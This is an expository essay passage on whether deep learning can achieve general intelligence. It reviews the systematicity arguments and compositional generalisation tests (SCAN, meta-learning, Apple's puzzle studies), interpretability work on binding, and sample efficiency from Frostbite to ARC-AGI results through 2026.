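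In *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993), the philosopher David Chalmers points out that the argument's fourth step makes no exception for networks that implement symbol systems. If the argument were valid, even those networks couldn't combine meanings, yet everyone agrees that they can. He traces the mistake to the use of networks with one unit per concept as the main example. When a concept is a pattern spread over many units, the pattern can change with the concept's role in the sentence.

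Chalmers also trained two networks to turn active sentences such as "John loves Michael" into passive ones such as "Michael is loved by John". The first compressed each sentence into 13 numbers, and the second converted the numbers for an active sentence directly into those for its passive form, without extracting the separate words. After training on 75 of the 125 possible pairs, the second network converted the other 50 correctly, and the reverse conversion worked just as well. Chalmers concluded that networks can use the structure of a sentence in a way that no classical symbol program does.

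The test was easier than it looks. The compressing network had already trained on every sentence, including the 50 test pairs, and because those pairs were a random sample, each name had probably appeared in each position during training. His reply to Fodor and McLaughlin is stronger. A brain wired differently wouldn't be systematic either, so the fact that some networks aren't systematic is no objection. A theory of the mind needs a kind of network that is systematic and an explanation, which nobody had in 1993, of why normal development reliably produces it.

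### Marcus on variables

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of deep learning, made the problem more specific. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that people reason with variables, placeholders that can stand for anything of a given type, and that the mind must be able to bind a variable to a particular value. Anyone who understands the rule "the output is the same as the input" can apply it to something completely new.

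His standard example is a network that learns to repeat binary numbers. If all the training numbers are even, the last digit is always 0. After seeing these examples, most people given 1111 will answer 1111, but the network tends to answer 1110. Each output digit has its own weights, and the weights for the last digit were never trained to produce a 1, so what the network learned about the other digits doesn't help. Seven-month-old babies seem to do better at a similar task. In a 1999 experiment by Marcus and colleagues, they listened to invented syllables in a pattern such as ABA ("ga ti ga") and could then tell ABA from ABB in new syllables.

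Marcus listed ten concerns about deep learning in a 2018 essay, *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. Three of them bear on structure:

- Deep learning has no natural way to deal with hierarchy. Sentences contain clauses inside other clauses, but the language networks of the time treated them as strings of words.
- It struggles with open-ended inference, such as working out the difference between "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary".
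- It needs a great deal of data because it can't learn an abstraction from a definition. If "schmister" means a sister aged between 10 and 21, a person knows at once whether they have one.

The third complaint has held up worst. Two years after the essay, GPT-3 could use an invented word after reading its definition. The first two are harder to judge from examples, because a network might handle any particular sentence by having read many like it. A fair test needs material that the network can't have encountered.

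### SCAN

Lake and Baroni designed such a test in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). Their miniature language, SCAN, has 13 words, which make 20,910 possible commands. The network has to translate each command into a series of actions, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. They tried 180 versions of the recurrent networks then standard in machine translation, which read a sentence one word at a time. Between experiments, they changed only how they divided the commands between training and testing.

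| Commands held back for the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| All those needing more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations that include "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All combinations that include "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last test, the training data contained "jump" only as a standalone command, along with "run", "run twice", "run left" and thousands of other commands without "jump". This is very nearly the case Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, and the networks failed almost completely on commands that combined "jump" with other words. They did better on "turn left" because its action, LTURN, also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so the training data included examples of it combined with other actions.

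The network's internal representations help explain the failure. On a scale where 1 means that the representations of two commands point in the same direction, "run" and "look" scored 0.73, while "jump" and its nearest neighbour scored only 0.15. The network therefore had no basis for treating "jump" as the same sort of word as "run". Lake and Baroni acknowledged that it might lack evidence, so they added some combinations with "jump" to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining combinations rose to 38.3% with eight examples and 88.4% with 32. This improvement suggests that the network did more than memorise, although a person who understood the rule wouldn't need 32 examples.

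These results held up for a while. According to the review *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), later recurrent networks still got only 12.5% on the "jump" test. The SCAN networks did almost as well as Chalmers's network on random held-out examples without having learned the rule, so his network's perfect score doesn't by itself show that it learned one.

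### Training a network to combine parts

Six years later the same researchers said they had solved the problem. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023), Lake and Baroni trained an ordinary transformer in a new way. Each training example was a tiny new language. The network saw a few invented words paired with rows of coloured discs, and then had to interpret a new phrase. In one language "fep" might mean a red disc and "blicket" might mean "three times", so "fep blicket" would mean three red discs. The words had different meanings in the next example, so memorising them didn't help. The network could succeed only by working out the meanings within each example and combining them.

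People who took the same test without special training gave the rule-following answer about 80% of the time. The network did about as well and made similar mistakes. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), a review that Brenden Lake co-wrote, treats the similar mistakes as an advantage over symbol systems, because people use rough heuristics that a perfectly rule-following program never would.

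Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the network its creators had called "perfectly systematic". They kept the invented languages and their examples the same but asked about 100 different phrases, trying every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 of the phrases, sometimes right on 24, and never right on the other 25. One phrase it got right only some of the time differed by a single word from a phrase it had mastered. Its accuracy also depended on which colour it had to generalise to, though colour has nothing to do with the rule. On that same phrase, it was right 62% of the time when the colour was green and 16% when it was yellow.

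The network did worst on new rules. Its training had included only rules that produce between two and eight discs, and it could learn a word meaning "repeat three times" but not one meaning "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once". When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without any rules of length four, those networks couldn't reliably learn "repeat four times", although their training had included lengths three and five. It's hard to imagine a person who could learn to repeat something three or five times but not four.

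Nobody has tested people on these extra phrases, so the comparison with humans is incomplete. But the length results look like Marcus's findings with binary numbers. In both, the network learns a rule only over the range it was trained on. The length results are strong evidence against the *Nature* paper's claim to have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn, but weaker evidence about large language models, which train on far more varied material than coloured discs. GPT-4 scored 58% on the task in 2023, below the human participants, though it had no special training for it.

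### School mathematics with different numbers

Language models may do well on a test because its questions were in their training data. To check for this, a team at Apple turned 100 problems from a popular collection of school mathematics questions into templates in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). A program then filled in new names and numbers without changing the reasoning required. If a model had learned the method, its score should have stayed the same. Instead, scores varied from one set of questions to another and were usually lower than on the original questions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

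For the best models the fall was small, and part of it may have come from harder arithmetic or chance. In another experiment, the team added remarks that sound relevant but aren't, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five kiwis. These remarks did more damage, reducing accuracy by up to 65%, and even the strongest models of the time did worse. The models seem to have learned to use every number in a question. This is evidence that they reasoned poorly in 2024, but not necessarily that they lack the capacity to follow rules, since a model could follow rules perfectly well after misjudging which ones apply.

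### *The Illusion of Thinking*

By 2025 developers had introduced reasoning models, which are language models trained further to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested several of them on four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They chose puzzles because each one could be made harder without changing its rules, and a program could check every move.

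- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n-1$ moves.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row have to swap sides by sliding or jumping. With $n$ pieces of each colour it takes at least $(n+1)^2-1$ moves.
- In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there too.
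- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The team ran each puzzle 25 times at each size, and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models did at least as well as reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did clearly better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to about zero.

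Two further results seemed to point to a more fundamental problem than the difficulty of the puzzles. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model began to write out less of its reasoning, although it had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi made almost no difference, even though following a method should be much easier than finding one. Shojaee and colleagues cited Marcus and called for more research into whether such models can manipulate symbols at all.

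Objections came within days. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the experiment mistook limits on output for failures of reasoning. A long list of moves may not fit into the permitted output, and models sometimes cut their answers short for this reason. When asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one. Some of the River Crossing puzzles also had no solution, and the models scored zero on them. The Apple team used a boat for three people whenever there were more than three pairs, but a boat that size can't get six or more pairs across.

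The impossible puzzles were clearly a mistake. The objection about output length is only partly right, as arithmetic for the Tower of Hanoi shows. The table uses a rough guess of ten tokens per move, and its last two columns assume that mistakes are independent.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them | Chance of no mistakes if 99% of moves are right | If 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
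| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | About 0 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | About 0 | 0.03% |

The 64,000-token limit makes 13 disks impossible, and 12 as well if the model lists the moves in both its working and its answer. But the models began to fail at about eight disks, where the full solution fits easily within the limit. Small mistakes are a better explanation, since one wrong move spoils the answer, just as one wrong digit did in the sums that Schaeffer and colleagues studied. Such mistakes would also explain why giving the models the solution method didn't help, if they had already learned the method but made mistakes carrying it out.

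Slips can't explain every failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but it went wrong after about four moves in River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model did worse on River Crossing because the web contains fewer examples of it. If so, the model relied at least partly on examples of the puzzle in its training data, as the critics would expect.

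*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a rerun by a group in Spain, found evidence for both sides. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when the researchers let them solve it a few moves at a time, which removes the problem of output length. In River Crossing, models solved cases with more than 100 pairs once the researchers had excluded the impossible ones. This is less impressive than it sounds, because crossings that large require a boat that holds at least four people, so two pairs can row over and one pair can row back until everyone is across.

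Later in 2025, a team at the company Cognizant solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. Their system prompted a small language model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several answers. People still had to supply the method, and an outside program kept track of the disks, so this is a success for a combined system more than for a network alone. But the result suggests that the collapse came from accumulated errors, not from an inability to apply the rule.

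Fodor and Pylyshyn made a similar allowance for people. They attributed human failures on complicated sentences to limits of memory and attention, and noted that people do better with pencil and paper. Excusing people on these grounds but not language models would be inconsistent. The models in the Apple study are also well out of date, so the number of disks they could manage is weak evidence about the systems of December 2026.

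### Symbol-like mechanisms inside networks

Tests like these measure only a network's answers, so they can't determine whether it applied a rule or reached them some other way. Researchers can also examine the network's internal activity, change part of it and see how the answer changes.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used this method to study binding, the ability that Marcus thought networks lacked. They gave Meta's LLaMA model, in a version with about 30 billion parameters, short texts stating, for example, that Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, and asked which city Bob lives in. The model has to keep France with Alice and Thailand with Bob. They found that it does this by adding a kind of label, which they call a binding ID, to its representations of both members of a pair:

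$$\text{Alice} + \text{label}_1,\quad \text{France} + \text{label}_1,\quad \text{Bob} + \text{label}_2,\quad \text{Thailand} + \text{label}_2$$

To answer the question, the model finds the country with the same label as Bob. If this account is correct, swapping the labels on the two countries should make the model answer that Alice lives in Bangkok. It did, and accuracy on questions about the first person fell from 99% to 0%. When the researchers also swapped the labels on the people, so that the pairs matched again, accuracy returned to 97%. Random changes had almost no effect. The labels also worked when the researchers transferred them from one task to another, so they don't depend on particular names or countries. This mechanism, which nobody designed, resembles Smolensky's proposal, with addition in place of the tensor product.

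In practice, the mechanism is less uniform than this. Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task where the model used a different method. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which examined nine models with up to 72 billion parameters, found that they often look up a pair by its position in the text. A symbol system would treat every position alike, but this lookup works well for pairs near the beginning or end and poorly for those in the middle, where the models rely on two other mechanisms.

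Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied the same ABA and ABB patterns that Marcus had used with babies. They showed Llama3-70B, another Meta model, two examples of a pattern made of random words, followed by an unfinished third. It completed the pattern correctly 95% of the time. A transformer's attention layers contain many separate units called attention heads, and the researchers identified three groups of heads that work in sequence:

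1. Heads in the early layers compare the words in each example and represent them by their place in the pattern, as an A or a B.
2. Heads in the middle layers predict whether an A or a B comes next.
3. Heads in the later layers find the word that the A or B stands for in the unfinished example.

To check the first two steps, the researchers used pairs of prompts in which the same word was an A in one and a B in the other. Copying the relevant activity between the prompts pushed the model towards the answer for the other pattern, so the activity must represent the word's role and not just the word. Disabling the heads in any of the groups quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, while disabling other heads in the same layers had little effect until almost all were disabled. The last step corresponds to a basic operation in programming, using a variable to look up its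 value.

### Did the critics turn out to be right?

Yang and colleagues think their result contradicts the claim that symbol processing has to be innate, since a network acquired it by learning to predict text, but supports the claim that abstract reasoning needs symbols of some sort. On this reading, Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that the mind needs symbols, and their fifth step describes what large language models have partly done.

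A critic could still reply that the transformer's designers built in some of the machinery. For example, attention separates keys from values, much as a program separates a variable's name from its contents. Li and Webb (2026) tested this in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. They measured how often changing only a network's internal representation of a word's role switched its answer to that of the opposite pattern. A high rate means the network uses an abstract role to find the answer.

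| What they varied | Less variety | More variety |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200: about 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Words in the vocabulary | 50: 0% | 500: close to 100% |
| Rules (with 100 words) | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |

The variety of the training data made a large difference, while the design of the network made very little. Removing the transformer's special features one at a time left the rate at 90% or higher. Even a plain network with no attention, much the same kind that Marcus had criticised in the 1990s, reached 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps.

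Li and Webb also ran a test similar to SCAN's "jump" test. During training, some words appeared only as A and others only as B, and the test swapped their roles. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed when every word had a fixed role in training, although they did well on ordinary tests. Networks with larger vocabularies passed. A network can score well by memorizing which words go where, but as variety increases this shortcut stops working and the network learns the rule. This may be why SCAN's networks failed, since they had only a handful of verbs to learn from.

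These findings partly explain why development reliably leads to systematic networks, which Chalmers said had not been explained, but the explanation is far from complete. The small networks reproduced only the first of the three groups of heads in Llama3-70B, and nobody yet knows how the plain network does it. The patterns are also much simpler than the nested clauses that concerned Marcus.

Goodale and Mascarenhas still consider the challenge unmet, and *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) also argues that networks lack human-like compositionality. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* agrees that a gap remains, but calls it "smaller than ever before". The symbols inside language models are imperfect. In Llama3-70B, the representations of A and B still contain traces of the words they stand for, so the content of a problem can affect how well the model reasons. Yang and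 colleagues point out that psychologists have found the same effect in people.

The argument from systematicity is now a much weaker reason to think that deep learning can't reach general intelligence. The argument was always compatible with a network implementing symbols, and there is now good evidence that training can produce such a network, at least for simple rules. Critics can still argue that learned symbols are less reliable than built-in ones, and Marcus now says that the best AI systems work because developers have added symbolic tools to them. His claim is about how these systems are engineered, and it could be true even if neural networks do most of the processing.

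## Can deep learning master new tasks from little experience?

Even a network that can learn a rule may need much more practice than a person, as the SCAN networks did with "jump". Slow learning would be a serious limitation, because general intelligence includes learning tasks as well as doing them, and nobody has collected a million labelled examples of most things people do at work.

### Handwritten characters and Frostbite

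The best-known version of this criticism comes from *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, a 2016 paper by four cognitive scientists (Lake, Ullman and colleagues). It argues that people learn quickly because they already know a lot when they start. Infants expect objects to be solid and to keep existing when out of sight (intuitive physics), and they understand that other people have goals and beliefs (intuitive psychology). Children and adults then build models of cause and effect from reusable parts, and each thing they learn makes the next one easier. The paper claims only that all this is in place long before people attempt the kinds of tasks researchers use to test networks, without insisting that any of it is innate.

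Their first example is handwriting. MNIST, the standard test of digit recognition, has 6,000 training images of each digit, and networks trained on it are almost as accurate as people. But a person who sees one unfamiliar character can recognise it in someone else's handwriting, draw new copies, break it into strokes, and invent new characters that fit the same alphabet.

The second example is Frostbite, an Atari game from 1983. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, while avoiding bears and geese, and must finish within a time limit. DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play this and 48 other Atari games from the pixels and the score. For each situation $s$ and possible action $a$, the network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect from taking that action and playing as well as possible afterwards, then picks the action with the highest estimate.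 DQN matched or beat a professional gamer on 29 of the 49 games, but it did badly at Frostbite, which requires planning several steps ahead.

| Player | Practice | Frostbite score |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | None | 66 |
| Professional gamer | About 2 hours | 4,335 |
| Tomer Ullman, after a two-minute video | 15 minutes | 7,810 (one session) |
| DQN (2015) | 924 hours | Less than a tenth of the gamer's |
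| BBF (2023) | 1.85 hours | 2,419 |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | 46 hours | 5,183 |

DQN had nearly 500 times as much practice as the gamer. A later version eventually reached 83% of the gamer's score, but after its first two hours of play it was still below 3.5%, compared with 1.5% for random play. The testing procedures differ slightly, so only the large gaps are informative.

The last two rows show that deep learning systems have come much closer to people's learning speed on Frostbite since 2016, though people still learn it faster. Researchers now often use Atari 100k, a test that allows each system about two hours of real-time play per game. According to *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), which introduced BBF, a system called EfficientZero beat the human score on 14 of 26 games under this limit and BBF beat it on 12. At Frostbite, BBF averaged more than half the gamer's score in *Sample-Efficient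 Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), though its five runs varied widely. In *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026), DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and practises inside it, passed the gamer's score with a twentieth of DQN's practice.

Lake and colleagues also pointed out that people can switch to a new goal immediately. Someone who has learned Frostbite can try to get the lowest possible score, touch every ice floe exactly once, or beat a friend by only a little. DQN would need retraining for each new goal.

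One reviewer raised a good objection to Lake and colleagues' argument, writing that people and DQN "may be better seen as solving different tasks", because a person has years of experience with related problems and DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said their point was that a machine that learns like a person also has to bring knowledge to new tasks. But a network can get prior knowledge by training on something else first, so their argument is less damaging to deep learning than it first appears.

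Language models can use prior knowledge to learn new tasks from little experience. In *Code to Control* (2026), a language model wrote programs to play six Atari games. The model was called only 120 times in total, but its programs outscored a standard reinforcement-learning method that had practised each game for 100,000 steps. But prior knowledge helps more with some tasks than others. In *AtariBench* (2026), models that read images and text played Atari games directly, and networks trained on a single game ranked first on 14 of the 16 games that both played.

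### How much experience do people start with?

If prior training counts as experience, a language model has had far more of it than a child, at least in words. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, use an estimate that a child encounters 2 to 7 million words a year, or at most 84 million by the age of 12. DeepMind's Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, which is about 12,000 times that maximum.

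Some of the difference may come from how developers train models. The winning design in the first BabyLM competition trained on no more than 100 million words, yet it scored higher on the competition's language tests than models trained on trillions. However, those tests cover grammar and simple understanding, and no model trained on a child-sized amount of text has nearly as much general knowledge as a large model. Children also learn from seeing, touching and talking to people, but that can't fully explain the difference, because blind children learn to speak too.

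A more ambitious reply is that evolution did the earlier training, so a model's training run should be compared with hundreds of millions of years of natural selection plus a childhood. This must be partly true, since a newborn's brain is not a random network. But the human genome is too small to hold much of what a trained network holds. Its about 3 billion letters, at two bits each, come to 750 megabytes, and most of the genome isn't about the brain. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes, almost 200 times as much.

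The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. Evolution can have passed on a wiring plan, some instincts and good rules for learning, but not a large store of facts, and certainly no knowledge of Atari games. The critics therefore have a reasonable case, since people seem to start with something compact that makes them efficient learners, and engineers haven't found an equivalent. But a machine may not need one, because developers can train it on a trillion words.

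### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed a way to take these differences into account. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. A chess program that has played a hundred million games may be a superb player and still be a slow learner. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Very roughly:

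$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\;\; \frac{\text{skill reached}\times\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty measures how far the situations in the test differ from those in training. A student who reaches a given level in a language after 100 hours scores higher for learning efficiency than one who needs 1,000.

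Taken literally, the denominator in Chollet's formula counts everything in a language model's training against the model, even if the finished system can learn any job in an afternoon. The formula is a sensible measure of a learning method, but employers, and most people who wonder whether AGI is near, care more about how fast the finished system learns. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, uses a definition closer to this concern: AGI is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

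### An ARC puzzle

Chollet's test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Here is a small puzzle of the same kind, with numbers for colours and 0 for an empty square:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&2&0\\2&0&0\\0&2&0\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&2&0\\2&2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

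$$\begin{pmatrix}0&3&3\\3&0&0\\0&3&0\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\;?$$

In both pairs, squares fall until something stops them. The distance varies, since in the first pair the left square moves down two rows and the right one only one. Not every square reaches the bottom row either, because in the second pair one of the two squares in the middle column stops on top of the other. The colour makes no difference, so the answer has 3s along the bottom and one more in the centre.

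Real puzzles use larger grids, and each has its own rule, so a programmer can't write the rules in advance. Two to six examples are also far too few to train an ordinary network. To keep the test fair to people from any culture, the rules involve only very basic ideas, such as movement, counting, and whether two things are the same.

ARC-AGI-2, which came out in 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles usually combine two or more rules. In a harder version of the puzzle above, for example, the tallest stack might also turn red. ARC Prize removed puzzles that a computer could solve by trying everything, and kept only those that at least two people had solved in two attempts or fewer.

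People find most of these puzzles easy but don't solve them all. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, an analysis of the human scores, reports that two testers got 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles, while online crowd workers averaged 64% on a public set. For ARC-AGI-2, the median attempt took 2.3 minutes.

### Reasoning models and the first two tests

For five years, results on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles looked like good evidence that larger networks would not be enough. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and after several years of scaling, GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. Specialised programs did better, and ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's contest. But in December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model scored 75.7%, at an estimated cost of $200 per puzzle.

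ARC-AGI-2 brought scores back down. The o3 preview got about 4%, and the winning entry in the 2025 contest got 24%, at a cost of only $0.20 per puzzle. ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop", after systems that propose an answer, check it against the examples, and revise it. By December 2026, systems were scoring high on this test too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in that year's contest, and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that the puzzles were hidden and the system ran offline, so it could not look anything up or call a larger model.

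*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an open-source language model each write a program that might turn the "before" grids into the "after" grids, then run it to check. Another copy inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system had twelve hours on four modest GPUs to solve the 240 puzzles in the hidden sets, or about three minutes per puzzle, which is not much slower than a person.

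Chollet was right that text prediction alone didn't produce the ability to master new tasks from little experience. Even in March 2026, language models that answered without reasoning first did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. But fixing this took a much smaller change than many critics had expected. Reasoning models are still deep networks, with further training and more time to work on each problem. The puzzles are therefore evidence that scaling alone isn't enough, but only weak evidence that deep learning can't produce this ability.

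A high score could also partly reflect practice. Developers have known the format since 2019 and can generate as many similar puzzles as they like. A system that has trained on thousands of them isn't meeting a new kind of task. o3's score fell from 75.7% on the first test to 4% on the second, which suggests that it had learned something narrower than its first score implied.

### AlexNot

A neural network may not be the most efficient way to solve such puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a solver with no neural network. It searches for the program that best compresses the examples, meaning one that is short and makes few errors. For the puzzle above, "drop every square" is much shorter than a list of where each square ends up. AlexNot starts with a set of candidate programs, changes and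 recombines them, and keeps the best, as in evolution. Hand-written pattern-matchers for basic ideas determine where it searches first.

AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. That is low by the standards of late 2026, but each puzzle took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035, less than 1/5,000 of the cost for NVARC, the purely neural system that won the 2025 contest. Case and Danger then combined the two systems and scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. NVARC alone had won with 24%, but possibly on different hidden puzzles, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

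The result supports one of Lake and colleagues' claims, that a little of the right starting knowledge can replace an enormous amount of training. Case and Danger say they don't want the field to give up neural networks, and they think the two approaches work better together. In a sense, the leading entries of 2026 already combine the two, since a network writes the programs and an ordinary computer runs them.

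Deep learning can also need less data than its reputation suggests. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch, without any text, for an hour and a half. Its training data was about a thousand puzzles, including the worked examples from the test puzzles but not their answers. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, about half AlexNot's score. Faisal reports that by the end of 2026, another model trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, had reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. So a network can learn from a few examples without first training on the whole Internet, although it seems to need many puzzles of the same general kind.

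### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is closer to Frostbite. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. At each step the system receives a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, and it must work out what the objects are, what the actions do, and what counts as winning. People can solve every game. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score compares how many actions a system takes on each level with how many people took when they were also new to the game. A system gets 100% if it completes every level with no more actions than the human baseline. The score is nearly a direct measure of learning from little experience, at least within the game.

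| Date (2026) | System | Score on hidden games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved | 99.9% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2, standard set-up | 81.2% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra, standard set-up | 70.3% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra, with its reasoning preserved | 100% |

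ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The test cost about $26,000 in the standard set-up and $19,000 in the other. So by ARC Prize's measure, a deep learning system now learns unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people, though not more cheaply.

The two set-ups differ only in what the model can remember. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, the software around the model (the "harness") keeps its earlier reasoning and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI had found in July that this makes a large difference. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its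 earlier reasoning was kept.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, discounts the higher score because of the gap. That seems too harsh, since preserving a model's reasoning gives it no information about the game, and a person who could remember only what they had written down would also play worse. The standard score is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms, and the higher one for judging what such a system can do.

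It is fairer to ask how much people are helping when the harness is more elaborate. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan moves. This method raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing its weights. The researchers supplied the scientific method, and the model only had to follow it. But Tufa Labs, which led the contest in July and went on to win it, kept its harness simple. According to ARC Prize, the team credited its gains to better models and the use of images, not to hand-built tools. Astra also wrote compact symbolic descriptions of the games without such a harness.

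In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus calls it "extraordinarily" vindicating that an OpenAI product builds symbolic world models, which he had advocated for almost a decade. A world model is an internal representation of how an environment works, which a system can use to predict and plan. Marcus adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

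*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where people have already worked out exact concepts, and generalise poorly elsewhere. It recommends training small specialist models on carefully chosen material instead. ARC games are much more like programming than like most jobs, because the rules are exact, every move has a definite result, and a wrong theory soon fails. Someone learning to manage a hospital ward gets slower and more confusing feedback, so Astra's score is only modest evidence that it could learn that job as fast as a person.

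Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that deep networks can't learn new things quickly. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. Its agents try a few moves, then record in files which rules they have confirmed and which they have ruled out. Lake and colleagues had described human learning as building and testing models, and the agents do this fairly literally. If pretraining corresponds to evolution and childhood, learning within a prompt corresponds to an adult learning something new, and the agents learn these games quickly.

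### Learning after deployment

An adult who learns a game is still better at it a month later, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed once its developer releases it, so anything it learns during a task is lost afterwards unless some software saves it. Simply continuing to train the network runs into catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the network had already learned, and loss of plasticity, in which the network gradually becomes unable to learn anything new.

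Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) that a network can lose its ability to learn as it is trained on one task after another. In one experiment, they gave a network a long series of small tasks made from ImageNet, each requiring it to tell two categories apart. In an earlier report of this work, accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a network with a single layer of weights. Over time, many of the network's units had stopped responding to any input, and some of its weights had grown very large.

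Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps a running measure of how much each unit contributes and occasionally resets a few of the least useful ones to small random weights, like those of a new network. This kept the network able to learn. The experiments measured how well it learned each new task, not how well it remembered the old ones, so they provide little evidence about forgetting.

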